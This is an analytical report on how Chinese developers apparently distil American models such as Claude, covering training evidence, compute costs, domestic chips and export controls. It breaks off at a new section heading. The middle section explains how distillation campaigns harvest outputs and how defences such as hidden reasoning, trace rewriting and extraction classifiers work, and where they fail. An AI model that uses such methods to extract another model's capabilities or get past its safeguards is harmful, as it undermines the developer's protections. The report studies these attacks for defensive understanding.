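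Some American officials doubt that China can gain much from distillation. Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at preventing distillation, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" because they distil American models, as quoted in National Herald's *US-China AI race heats up over alleged model ‘distillation’*. His argument works only if Chinese developers do little besides distillation. A developer can start with a teacher model's answers and then improve its own model with further training, which is roughly what the two people close to the Chinese companies described.

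There is strong evidence that most of the named companies collected outputs from American models on a large scale, and it is reasonable to assume that they trained on many of them. It is much less certain that distillation was the core of their strategy. The companies' internal training records could show how they used the outputs, but measuring the benefit would require comparing similar models trained with and without the outputs.

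## What training experiments show distillation can and cannot transfer

Nobody outside Moonshot can compare Kimi K3 with a version trained without Claude's answers, but researchers have made similar comparisons on much smaller models. They found that a few thousand good examples can greatly improve an already capable model at mathematics. The evidence that distillation helps with long tasks using software tools is weaker, and models that outperformed the ones they learned from needed more than training to copy answers.

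### The forms of distillation

The original form of distillation trains the student to match the teacher's probabilities for the next token. Training minimises the sum Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v)) over all tokens v, where p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's, and the sum is zero when the two agree exactly. If the teacher gives one word 60% and another 35%, the student learns both numbers from a single example, whereas a written answer would contain only the word the teacher picked.

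A student model trained on the teacher's text learns to predict it one token at a time, as in pretraining. If the text includes the teacher's reasoning steps, the student can also learn how to work through similar problems. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) traces training on whole written outputs to 2016 and training on reasoning to 2023.

A student that only copies good answers doesn't practise recovering from its own mistakes. In "on-policy" distillation, the student attempts the problem and the teacher evaluates the attempt. A developer with access to the teacher's probabilities can check how likely the teacher was to write each token of the attempt, which shows roughly where the student went wrong. Without that access, the developer can have the teacher write a score for the attempt and use it in reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring attempts. The teacher can also write the problems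 the student practises on.

Closed models' paid interfaces allow only some of this:

| Form | What the developer needs from the teacher | Possible through a closed interface? |
|---|---|---|
| Matching probabilities | Probabilities for all possible next tokens | No, though some interfaces give them for a few likely tokens |
| Copying answers | Text | Yes |
| Copying reasoning | The full reasoning steps | Usually only a summary |
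| Token-by-token evaluation | The teacher's probability for each token the student wrote | No |
| Grading | A written score | Yes |
| Writing practice problems | Problems, ideally with tests | Yes |

"Yes" means technically possible, not permitted.

Developers who cannot see a teacher's probabilities lose an effective training method. For its 2025 technical report on Qwen3, Alibaba tested two ways to improve a small model that it had already trained on a larger model's answers. The small model initially scored 55.0% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult problems from an American school competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6%. From the same starting point, on-policy distillation, which uses the teacher's probabilities, raised it to 74.4% with about a tenth of the computing time. The teacher was one of Alibaba's own models. Chinese developers can use this method with their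 own large models or each other's open-weight ones, but not with Claude.

Claude can grade a student model's answers, but this looks less useful. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Nathan Lambert, who has long worked on open models, argues that graders give messy signals and that the strongest American models cost too much to use throughout reinforcement learning. In February 2026 Anthropic attributed 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, which supports his argument, because that many grades would cover fewer than 10,000 problems if the student made 16 attempts at each. Lambert thinks DeepSeek more likely used the exchanges to start a model of its own or run a small experiment.

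### From copying style to copying reasoning

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), an early study, found that training open models on ChatGPT's outputs gave them its style but did little to improve their factual answers, coding or problem solving. The models had 1.5 to 13 billion weights and were trained on up to 150 million tokens of this imitation data. They became better at following instructions, and human raters often thought their answers were as good as ChatGPT's. Starting with a better base model helped more than adding imitation data.

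Three results from early 2025 seemed to contradict this. In the s1 project, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on 1,000 problems, with reasoning steps written by Google's Gemini. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the researchers made it reason for longer. The test has only 30 problems, so the initial gain was seven more correct answers. LIMO, a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, also reached 57% with the same base model and 817 examples.

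DeepSeek used far more data, training several smaller models on 800,000 examples, most of them containing reasoning from R1. One of these students, a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, not far below R1's 79.8%. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen model of the same size with large-scale reinforcement learning and no teacher, and it scored only 47.0%. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites a study in which a small DeepSeek student improved from 14.6% to 45.8% on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples.

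Unlike in 2023, the new examples included long reasoning steps, and the base models were much better. Alibaba had pretrained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many as Meta used for the small LLaMA models of 2023. A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so they probably taught the student to apply at length what it already knew, which is how LIMO explains its result. A company that wants to distil this way therefore still needs a strong pretrained model.

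### Skilled students and long tasks

Distillation may help less when the student model is already capable. *Compete Then Collaborate* (2026) collected Python solutions from several commercial frontier models and kept only those that passed hidden tests. Training on these solutions either failed to improve students that were already competent coders or made them worse. The same students did improve through reinforcement learning on the verified tasks, with the tests used to score their answers.

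Anthropic says most of the Chinese campaigns targeted coding and work with software tools, but the public experiments on such skills are small. In one experiment, *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) trained a student model with 8 billion weights on a 27-billion-weight teacher's verified work on software projects. The student then solved an average of 23.0 of 46 tasks, up from 20.0. If the training had no effect, a result at least this strong would occur by chance about 18% of the time. Because the data set was small and some records of the teacher's work were cut short, the experiment is only weak evidence that imitation doesn't help here. Training on every recorded action did worse than training only on the edits to files, which suggests that much of what a model does during a long task isn't worth copying.

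Anthropic claims that its research found "significant uplift" in coding, tool use and reasoning from fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. It also claims that a distilled model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the exchanges contain little about those subjects. This would fit the idea that student models learn a general way of reasoning. But Anthropic gave no figures, so nobody can compare its findings with public results.

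### Better teachers do not always produce better students

In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026), the teacher is a procedure that calls a model 3 to 85 times per problem. More calls almost always improved the teacher, but the students' results showed no clear trend. A student with 4 billion weights overtook the teacher, but one with 1.7 billion never caught up, whatever mix of data the researchers tried and however many of its weights they adjusted.

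*Beyond Imitation* cites other evidence that small models can struggle with the reasoning of much stronger ones. It proposes a direct test: show the student part of a correct solution and measure how often it can finish. The style of the reasoning also matters. *TraceForge* (2026) kept the questions and answers the same but replaced the teacher's reasoning with reasoning in a style familiar to the student, which raised scores by 3.7 and 7.1 points in the two comparisons.

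Lambert reports that the leading open research projects have had the same difficulty using the strongest models as teachers. In one of them, OpenThoughts, Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, even though R1 scored higher on the tests. If this is also true of large students, an American developer that withholds its newest model hinders its rivals less than it might expect, because an older Claude or a Chinese open-weight model could teach nearly as well. But a student the size of Kimi K3 may have much less trouble learning from a strong teacher than a model with 1.7 billion weights would.

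### Passing the teacher

Some students outperform their teachers. In *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), the teacher averaged 73.82% on six tests. A student with 8 billion weights reached about 66% with ordinary on-policy distillation and 76.11% with a modified version, which also beat the teacher on four of the six tests. This is less surprising than it sounds because the teacher, which has 30 billion weights, uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, fewer than the student does.

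Reinforcement learning can take a student further than the teacher's examples can, because the reward can come from a test. *Compete Then Collaborate* shows this advantage in programming. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) describes a limit when a frontier model writes the practice problems, since what the student can learn from them depends on how much physics that model knows. This limit should be looser in programming and some areas of mathematics, where a program can confirm that a solution is correct even if the teacher could not have found it.

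### How much text the campaigns collected

The earlier estimate of a thousand tokens per exchange may be too low, because answers with extended reasoning or code can be much longer. If each exchange has 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February would contain 32 to 160 billion tokens, equal to about 0.2% to 1% of the 14.8 trillion tokens DeepSeek used to pretrain V3.

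Sixteen million exchanges is little data for pretraining, in which a model learns languages, facts and programming almost from nothing, and many facts appear in only a handful of documents. But it is a lot for later training. Lambert estimates that a typical set of worked examples has around a million prompts, and DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to train the models it distilled from R1. Even if the developers discarded nine out of ten exchanges as failures, duplicates or grading requests, they would have 1.6 million left between them.

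Anthropic's September counts add up to about 190 million exchanges. On the same assumptions, that is 380 billion to 1.9 trillion tokens, or roughly 3% to 13% of V3's pretraining data. Not all of this was training material, but Alibaba's share alone would be enough for many post-training datasets. Collecting more helps less and less unless the new questions cover something different. Lambert says good questions are now often harder to get than good answers.

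Training on the answers takes little computing power. V3 uses 37 billion weights for each token, so one pass over 160 billion tokens would need 6 × 37 billion × 160 billion operations, or about 3.6 × 10²². The 2,000 H100s in the background section's example would finish in about 12 hours. Anthropic's argument that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips seems to apply mainly to the reinforcement learning that follows. A former Alibaba engineer quoted by The Standard described the attraction as getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

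### What defences achieve, and what they cost

Hiding a model's reasoning makes its outputs much less useful for distillation. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) trained a small student model on school-level word problems. The student scored about 3% after training on final answers alone, and 52–55% after training on the full reasoning of frontier models. Training on summaries of the reasoning gave results in between, so a company that shows summaries still helps distillers to some extent. The *TraceForge* result also suggests that a student doesn't always need its teacher's own reasoning.

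Hiding a model's reasoning makes it harder for ordinary users to check how it reached an answer and deprives researchers of useful material. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the s1 project depended on Gemini's reasoning, which Google later hid, probably because it feared distillation.

A company can also alter the model's outputs so that they remain useful to readers but teach a student less. Allouah and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on the same word problems. One estimates which wording would help a student most and avoids it. The other, their own, blends the teacher's probabilities with those of a smaller model. They compared a student that treated all examples equally with one that gave more weight to the most useful examples:

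| Defence | Teacher's accuracy | Student, equal weights | Student, useful examples favoured | Time to generate an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 57% | 57% | 1× |
| Avoiding useful wording | 82% | 34% | 52% | 2.9× |
| Blending with a smaller model | 82% | 39% | 49% | 1.6× |

Both defences look strong against the first student and much weaker against the second. They also made the teacher give wrong answers about 40% more often, for every user. Few companies would accept that many extra errors to take five to eight points off a copier's score. The tests used small models and simple problems, so the trade-off could be better or worse for a frontier model.

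In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model write good reasoning and then rewrite it to be less useful for training. This lowered the scores of student models that were already fairly capable, with 4 and 8 billion weights. Asking the model for less useful reasoning in a single step left students within 3% of their normal scores. Allouah and colleagues found that rewriting can also make the reasoning considerably worse for human readers.

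Such results depend heavily on what researchers assume about the attacker. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai, Aerni and colleagues (2026) found that a defence could prevent most of the benefit under one set of assumptions but fail after a small change in how the attacker used the interface. They recommend setting the attacker's assumed budget by the cost of the alternatives, such as training a comparable model from scratch. By that standard, a company competing at the frontier could afford far more queries than most academic tests allow.

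Detecting and blocking distillers has produced the largest reported effect. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, estimates that new measures cut the data harvested by 90 to 99%. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* describes the cut as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens extracted. The measures limit how reasoning can move between accounts and use a classifier to block attempts to extract it. Anthropic can count only the extraction it notices, and it calls the evidence early. If the same cut applied to the 190 million exchanges, between 1.9 and 19 million would still get through, more than a typical set of later training examples.

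Anthropic reports that the classifier wrongly flags less than 0.1% of legitimate use. If that rate is per request, a business that sends 100,000 legitimate requests a day could have up to 100 of them blocked. Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, which The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes as a measure against persistent abusers. Hindustan Times reports that the defences might cost the company 5–7% of its revenue. Anthropic presumably believes they work, since it is willing to risk losing that much.

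### Whether distillation can close the gap

A developer that only imitates can't start until its teacher model is available. If it needs one month to collect the teacher's answers and two more to train and test its own model, it will always be at least three months behind the teacher's release, and further behind the frontier if the American developer kept the teacher private first. Faster American progress would make the imitator's models improve faster too, but it wouldn't shorten the three-month delay.

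To catch up fully, a developer has to add something of its own. The experiments show that a student can outperform its teacher, but the teachers in them did not improve. While a Chinese developer spends months on reinforcement learning, its American rival is training the next model, usually with more computing power. DeepSeek took a similar view in its R1 paper, writing that distillation is economical but that going beyond current abilities may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. A developer might also combine several teachers and end up with a better all-round model than any of them, but nobody has demonstrated this at the frontier.

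Hindustan Times and Lambert draw nearly opposite conclusions from the growth of reinforcement learning. Hindustan Times reports that American companies now spend more than half of their computing resources on it and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, and concludes that distillers can copy skills that were expensive to develop. Lambert thinks copied examples now account for less of a model's final performance because reinforcement learning accounts for more. The experiments fit both arguments, because a teacher's examples can save a student much of the early work, but the student then needs its own reinforcement learning to go further.

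Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, who worked on technology policy in the Biden administration, estimates that the gap between US and Chinese AI could almost double without distillation. Hindustan Times puts the current gap at three to six months, so by his estimate it could grow to nearly six to 12 months. No published experiment supports a figure that precise, but it is plausible that distillation narrows the gap.

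ByteDance may provide a better test. In July its founder, Zhang Yiming, told staff that the company would not use distillation to improve its models. A Chinese technology blog paraphrased him as saying that distillation could keep narrowing the gap but would make it "difficult to truly surpass" the frontier. He acknowledged that the decision was causing ByteDance to fall behind, but the company can accept this because it has other sources of income. ByteDance also rents a lot of computing power abroad, so if its models keep falling behind those of Chinese rivals with fewer chips, a lack of chips is unlikely to be the reason.

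## What Chinese developers' own papers show

Chinese developers have published technical reports on most of their leading models, and these contain the strongest evidence that good engineering kept them close to the American frontier. Competitors have tested and reused many of the methods. The reports are much weaker evidence about chips and training data, because developers often leave those details out and outsiders can't check the ones they include.

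### How DeepSeek-V3 saved compute

DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, is a "mixture of experts" model. Most of its weights belong to many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), V3 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion for each token. Using all of them for every token would take about 18 times as much compute.

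A router may keep picking the same few experts, which leaves the others poorly trained and their chips idle. Developers usually penalise uneven choices during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert a bias that affects only its chance of being picked. After each training step, the software lowered the bias of overloaded experts and raised it for underused ones.

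DeepSeek also reduced the memory the model uses while writing. A model normally stores two sets of numbers, called keys and values, in every layer for every earlier token. V3 instead stores one compressed set of 576 numbers per layer for each token and reconstructs the keys and values from it when needed. With 61 layers and two bytes per number, this takes about 70 kilobytes per token. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the largest American open-weight model of the time, needs about 516 kilobytes. For a document of 100,000 tokens, V3 therefore needs 7 gigabytes and Llama needs 52, so one chip can serve more users with V3.

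The third saving came from doing most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which Nvidia's Hopper chips process twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Because 8-bit numbers are imprecise, DeepSeek scaled small blocks of them separately and kept the most sensitive parts of the model at higher precision. DeepSeek claimed to be the first to show that this works on an extremely large model. That is debatable, since the American start-up Inflection had announced a large model trained in 8-bit arithmetic a year earlier, though it did not publish a method that others could follow.

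DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, whose slower links are a serious handicap for a mixture-of-experts model because it constantly sends tokens to experts on other chips. DeepSeek wrote software that sends one batch of data while the chips calculate another, which hid nearly all the delay. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes how the company fitted each design decision to the limits of the hardware. This is the clearest case of engineering making up for an export control, though only for the link-speed limit in the 2022 rule, which BIS had already replaced by then.

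### The $5.6 million

DeepSeek reported using 2.664 million chip-hours to pretrain V3, 119,000 to teach it to handle longer texts and 5,000 for the later training stages. The total of 2.788 million chip-hours comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

The figure is believable. V3 used 37 billion weights on each of 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or 3.3 × 10²⁴. Dividing by the reported chip-hours gives about 343 trillion operations per second for each chip, or 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak, which is ordinary for a well-run cluster. Anyone can confirm the number of weights from the published files, but DeepSeek is the only source for the number of tokens and the chip-hours.

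DeepSeek's total for V3 leaves out earlier research and salaries. It covers rent for the 2,048 chips rather than their purchase price, which would have been about $60 million at $30,000 each. The later stages of training look especially cheap because DeepSeek used a model from its R1 series to produce reasoning examples for V3, and the total excludes the cost of developing that model.

The omitted research may well have cost more than the training run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent most of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and only a small part on the final training of released models. Chinese developers presumably also try many designs that fail. The $5.6 million is therefore the cost of repeating the training run with a finished design, and a company starting from nothing would have to pay much more.

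### Whether V3 beat the trend

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse. Llama took 30.84 million chip-hours on the better H100, 11 times as many as V3. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a similar multiple of V3's total.

Llama is a favorable comparison for V3, though, because Meta deliberately chose an older design that uses every weight for every token, to keep training stable. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI finished training in 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, or six times V3's figure. Researchers at Epoch AI and elsewhere have estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, matching the original GPT-4 in late 2024 should have taken about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. V3 used somewhat more but was also clearly better than the original GPT-4.

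Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in January 2025 that V3 fit the industry's existing trend of falling costs. He said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he considered a better model, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train some months earlier, and that costs were falling about fourfold a year. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and campaigns for export controls, and Anthropic has not published the records behind his figure. But the estimate for GPT-4 is consistent with his argument. V3 roughly followed the trend and may have been a little ahead of it. It looked like a leap partly because American developers had stopped publishing their methods and costs, so the public had nothing recent to compare it with.

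*Rethinking LLM Advancement* concludes that even effective hardware controls cannot completely stop progress in the countries they target. V3 supports this modest claim, but it doesn't show that compute was unimportant. DeepSeek still needed 2,048 good chips for almost two months, and more computing power for the experiments that produced the design.

### The models of 2026

Later Chinese models have more weights and use about twice as many training tokens. The last column repeats the V3 calculation for each model, leaving out reinforcement learning and other later training:

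| Model | Total weights | Used per token | Training tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash (April 2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
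| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
| LongCat-2.0 (June 2026) | 1.6 trillion | 48 billion | 35 trillion | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |

Kimi K3 is larger than any of these, with 2.8 trillion weights. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) puts the number used per token at 104 billion, based on the published configuration. If Moonshot trained it on 30 trillion tokens, pretraining took about 1.9 × 10²⁵ operations, close to the estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI's July 2025 estimate for xAI's Grok 4 is about 5 × 10²⁶, though that includes extensive reinforcement learning.

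*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) focuses on processing long texts efficiently. An ordinary model compares each new token with every earlier one, so the work per token grows with the length of the text. To reduce this work, V4 alternates two kinds of layer. One merges the stored entries for every four tokens into one and uses only the most relevant merged entries, up to 1,024 in V4 Pro. The other merges the entries for every 128 tokens into one and uses all the merged entries, about 7,800 for a million tokens. At that length, V4 Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the memory that the previous model, V3.2, needed.

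V4-Flash is a better test of overall efficiency. Before the later training stages, it beat V3.2 on 17 of 24 benchmarks, although its pretraining took about a quarter less compute than V3's. DeepSeek ran these tests itself, but anyone can rerun them because the weights are public. DeepSeek also reports that training repeatedly became unstable and that it doesn't fully understand why its two remedies worked.

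Moonshot claims a larger gain on its Kimi website, where it says that K3's design and better training data make the model about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability. K2 came out a year earlier, and this efficiency generally improves by a factor of about 2.8 in a year. If the claim is true, Moonshot roughly kept up with the trend. Outsiders can't check the claim without repeating both training runs.

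### Methods that spread

The best evidence that these methods work comes from the companies that adopted them. One such method is Muon, an optimiser, which is the rule that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. Most optimisers treat each weight separately, but Muon treats a whole matrix of weights at once and evens out the change so that a few directions don't dominate it. It does this by repeatedly adjusting the singular values of the change, which measure its strength in each direction. In DeepSeek's version, the last two steps replace each singular value *s* with 2*s* − 1.5*s*³ + 0.5*s*⁵, which brings values near 1 closer to 1.

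Keller Jordan, who later joined OpenAI, developed Muon with collaborators. Moonshot adapted it for large models, and *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that K2 was trained without a "loss spike", a sudden jump in errors that can ruin a run. Z.AI and DeepSeek then adopted Muon too. Z.AI's *GLM-5* (2026) reports that Muon worked poorly with DeepSeek's compressed memory. A small test model combining the two scored 33.5% on a programming benchmark, against 38.5% for a more conventional design. Applying Muon separately to each of the model's parallel attention units, or heads, raised the score to 36.7%. Moonshot later used a similar change in K3.

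Z.AI also adopted the sparse attention of DeepSeek's V3.2, in which a small component selects which earlier tokens the model attends to. It converted GLM-5 to this method with 20 billion tokens of extra training, compared with DeepSeek's 944 billion, and found that the new version handled long texts about as well as the old one. When a competitor modifies a method and reports where it fails, its results are better evidence than the inventor's own benchmarks.

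Another developer has also adopted Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention, which K3 uses in 69 of its 93 layers. The method keeps a fixed-size summary instead of an entry for every token. For each new token, the model looks up what the summary already holds under that token's key and writes in only the difference. The developer's paper, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), reports that replacing an earlier method of this kind with Moonshot's raised mathematics scores by two to six percentage points in tests on models with 5 to 15 billion weights.

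When Chinese developers publish their methods, they give up part of the advantage those methods bring. American developers can read the reports and run the same ideas on far more chips, while publishing little about their own methods. If Chinese engineering were the only factor, this exchange would tend to help the Americans more. But Chinese developers also learn from one another's reports, which saves each of them the cost of some experiments.

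### Chips and data in the reports

In its report on V3, DeepSeek gives the type and number of chips in its computing cluster. The V4 report has no section on the cluster, and DeepSeek says only that it tested one piece of software, which overlaps communication with calculation, on both Nvidia and Huawei chips. That test does not show which chips DeepSeek used to train the model, and the traces in the files suggest they were Blackwells.

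Moonshot has become less open too. *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025) notes that Moonshot trained K2 on H800s, but the company's launch post for K3 does not name the training chips. The post's footnotes mention H20s, but Moonshot used those to run benchmarks. This silence is weak evidence of smuggling, because a company that had rented restricted chips lawfully might also keep quiet to protect its supplier.

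The papers give equally little detail about training data. DeepSeek lists web pages, code, mathematics and scientific papers, and says it filters out automatically generated web text. Z.AI says it excludes AI-generated material from the mathematics and science documents used in pretraining. At K3's launch, *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* listed the model's training datasets as undisclosed. Moonshot published a technical report, the weights and three of its software tools 11 days later, according to *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026).

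All three developers describe distillation, mainly from their own models. DeepSeek trained separate specialists in mathematics, coding and other fields, then combined them in one model by on-policy distillation. Moonshot did much the same with nine specialists, according to *Kimi K3*, a set of outside notes on its report. DeepSeek calls the examples that first trained its specialists high-quality but does not say where it got them. If answers from Claude went into V4, these examples are a likely place for them.

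Z.AI is more forthcoming about how it chose problems for reinforcement learning. It picked mathematics and science problems that its previous model rarely solved but that "stronger teacher models" could, and it names GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The American models' results therefore helped determine what GLM-5 trained on, but this isn't distillation in the usual sense, because GLM-5 did not have to learn from their answers.

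### Training on Chinese chips

Meituan makes the boldest claim to independence from American hardware. Its online model description, *LongCat-2.0*, states that the company trained the model entirely on "AI ASIC superpods", large groups of specialised AI chips. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) calls LongCat-2.0 the largest model so far to complete its training on Chinese-made chips.

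Meituan has not named the chip. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* explains that outsiders inferred that it was Huawei's Ascend 910C from details such as memory size and network speed. The newsletter also calls the usual figure of 50,000 chips unofficial, but The Next Web's *China’s Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips* quotes the company giving that number.

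Even the amount of computing time is unclear. A July copy of the description, *LongCat-2.0*, gives "millions of accelerator-hours", while a later version gives "accelerator-days", which is 24 times as much. If the chips were 910Cs running at 30% of their peak of about 780 trillion operations per second, the training would have taken 12 million chip-hours, or 500,000 chip-days, so the figure in hours is consistent with an efficient run. Two million chip-days would mean the chips averaged only about 7% of their peak, although Meituan may have counted failed runs or treated each half of a 910C as a separate accelerator.

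The difference matters because it would show how much Meituan gave up by avoiding Nvidia. Nobody outside the company has published an audit of the cluster. DePue found no trace of Nvidia in the files, which fits Meituan's account. Benchmarks, mostly run by Meituan itself, put LongCat-2.0 near Gemini 3.1 Pro but behind Claude Opus 4.8 in coding. A Chinese company has political reasons to say it avoided Nvidia, but lying about a project that involved so many engineers and suppliers would be a considerable risk.

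Huawei has made similar claims since 2025. It reported training Pangu Ultra MoE, with 718 billion weights, on about 6,000 Ascend chips at 30% of their peak speed, compared with DeepSeek's 35% on H800s. In July 2025 anonymous critics alleged that a smaller Pangu model was derived from Alibaba's Qwen, citing similar patterns in the two models' weights. Huawei denied it. If the critics were right, some of the training credited to Ascend chips had happened elsewhere. The dispute did not concern Ultra MoE.

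Z.AI said in January 2026 that it had trained an image generator, GLM-Image, entirely on Huawei hardware. Some news reports later claimed the same for GLM-5. Z.AI's own report supports only the weaker claim that engineers had adapted GLM-5 to seven Chinese chip platforms. The work it describes is on the software that runs the finished model. Training a model is much harder than running it, because thousands of chips must exchange corrections to the model for weeks without a serious failure.

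The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train its next model on Huawei's Ascend chips, with Huawei engineers on site to help, but had gone back to Nvidia for training after repeated failures. Smaller projects have had similar trouble. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an image model whose developers needed substantial help from the manufacturer to get their software working on 224 Chinese K100 chips, which together have about the peak speed of 44 H100s.

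Much of the difficulty is in the software. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026), a field study of serving models on Ascend chips, notes that Huawei's version of a popular serving program replaces large parts of the original and supports only some of its features. Engineers have to redo work whenever either version changes. The software should improve over time and as more people use it, and *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) already describes further training of DeepSeek's V4 models on a large Ascend system. But better software can't provide the high-bandwidth memory that Chinese chipmakers lack.

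### The researchers, and what they say about chips

Most of DeepSeek's researchers trained in China. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, traced the careers of about 200 researchers named on DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. About a quarter had spent time at an American institution, in most cases only a year. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng said in 2024 that nobody on the team behind V2, where the compressed memory first appeared, had returned from abroad.

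This makes it hard to explain DeepSeek's work as knowledge brought back from American companies. Moonshot has closer American ties, since its founder, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and did research at Google. People also move between Chinese developers. Luo Fuli, who co-wrote the V3 report, now leads Xiaomi's model team.

The founders have been less confident about Chinese engineering than many commentators. In the same period Liang estimated that the best Chinese developers needed about twice the compute of the best foreign ones because of weaker model design and training methods, and twice again because they used data less efficiently. He said this before V3, and DeepSeek has improved since, but a fourfold disadvantage would be surprising if superior efficiency had been making up for the missing chips. In January 2026 Tang Jie, the founder of Z.AI, warned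 that the gap with the United States might be widening. At the same event Lin Junyang, then head of Alibaba's Qwen team, said that serving customers used up most of its compute, while American companies could devote far more to research.

DeepSeek's results support what founders say about the chip shortage, though founders who want more chips have reason to stress it. V4 Pro and V4-Flash share most of their design and had almost the same amount of training text, but Pro's pretraining took nearly four times as much compute. Before further training, the two scored close together on MMLU, a broad exam, at 90.1% and 88.7%. On a test of obscure facts, Pro scored 55.2% and Flash 30.1%, barely above V3.2's 28.3%. DeepSeek's new methods let Flash match the older, larger V3.2 on many tasks, but a large gain in factual knowledge took a bigger model and more compute.

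## What happened when access was restricted

If Chinese developers need foreign chips as badly as some of their founders say, losing a source of them should slow their work. The US government has cut off or narrowed a major source twice since early 2025. It stopped sales of the H20 chip for about three months, and in November 2026 it began requiring licences for large-scale rentals of computing power abroad. The effects of both restrictions are hard to measure because developers had stocks of chips and other routes to fall back on. While H20 sales were stopped, the visible problem was serving users. The rental rule is only weeks old, and the first reported delay seems to have more to do with American developers' defences against distillation than with the rule.

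### The H20 stop of 2025

The Financial Times reported that smugglers brought more than $1 billion worth of banned chips into China while Nvidia could not sell the H20 there. People often cite this as proof that a ban simply sends buyers to the black market.

Sales of $1 billion in three months don't by themselves show that smuggling increased during the H20 ban. Hopper chips cost about $30,000 each in Megaspeed's records, and DePue put Blackwells at about $70,000. At either price, $1 billion buys roughly 33,000 H100-equivalents. That is close to the rate before the ban, since CNAS's median estimate for 2024 was 140,000 smuggled chips, or 35,000 per quarter. Smuggling may well have increased anyway, because the newspaper could count only the sales it found.

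Smuggled chips were also a poor substitute for the H20, which Chinese companies wanted mainly for its fast memory. Nvidia told investors to expect about $8 billion in lost H20 sales in the quarter that ended in July 2025. That is about 670,000 chips at the average price Chinese buyers had paid, about $12,000. If all the smuggled chips were B200s, they provided about a third as many operations per second as the lost H20s would have, but only about 4% as much memory speed.

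Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that slow responses, usage limits and dropped connections became common for users of Chinese AI models. A few days after releasing Kimi K2 in July, Moonshot publicly acknowledged that the model was very slow. Moonshot had still managed to train and release it during the chip ban. Popular new models also overload servers in countries with no chip shortage, so the ban may not be the only cause of these problems.

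Reports disagreed about why DeepSeek's next model was late. Mint cites a report that DeepSeek held the model back to avoid performance problems like Moonshot's, which would mean DeepSeek lacked the chips to serve it. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) attributes the delay to the failed attempt to train on Huawei's chips, which Chinese officials had encouraged. Both explanations may be true, but the first would make the delay a result of the H20 ban and the second a result of Beijing's own policy.

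The three-month ban was also too short to show what a permanent one would do. The H20s already in Chinese data centres kept running, and the ban ended before many needed replacing.

### The rule of November 2026

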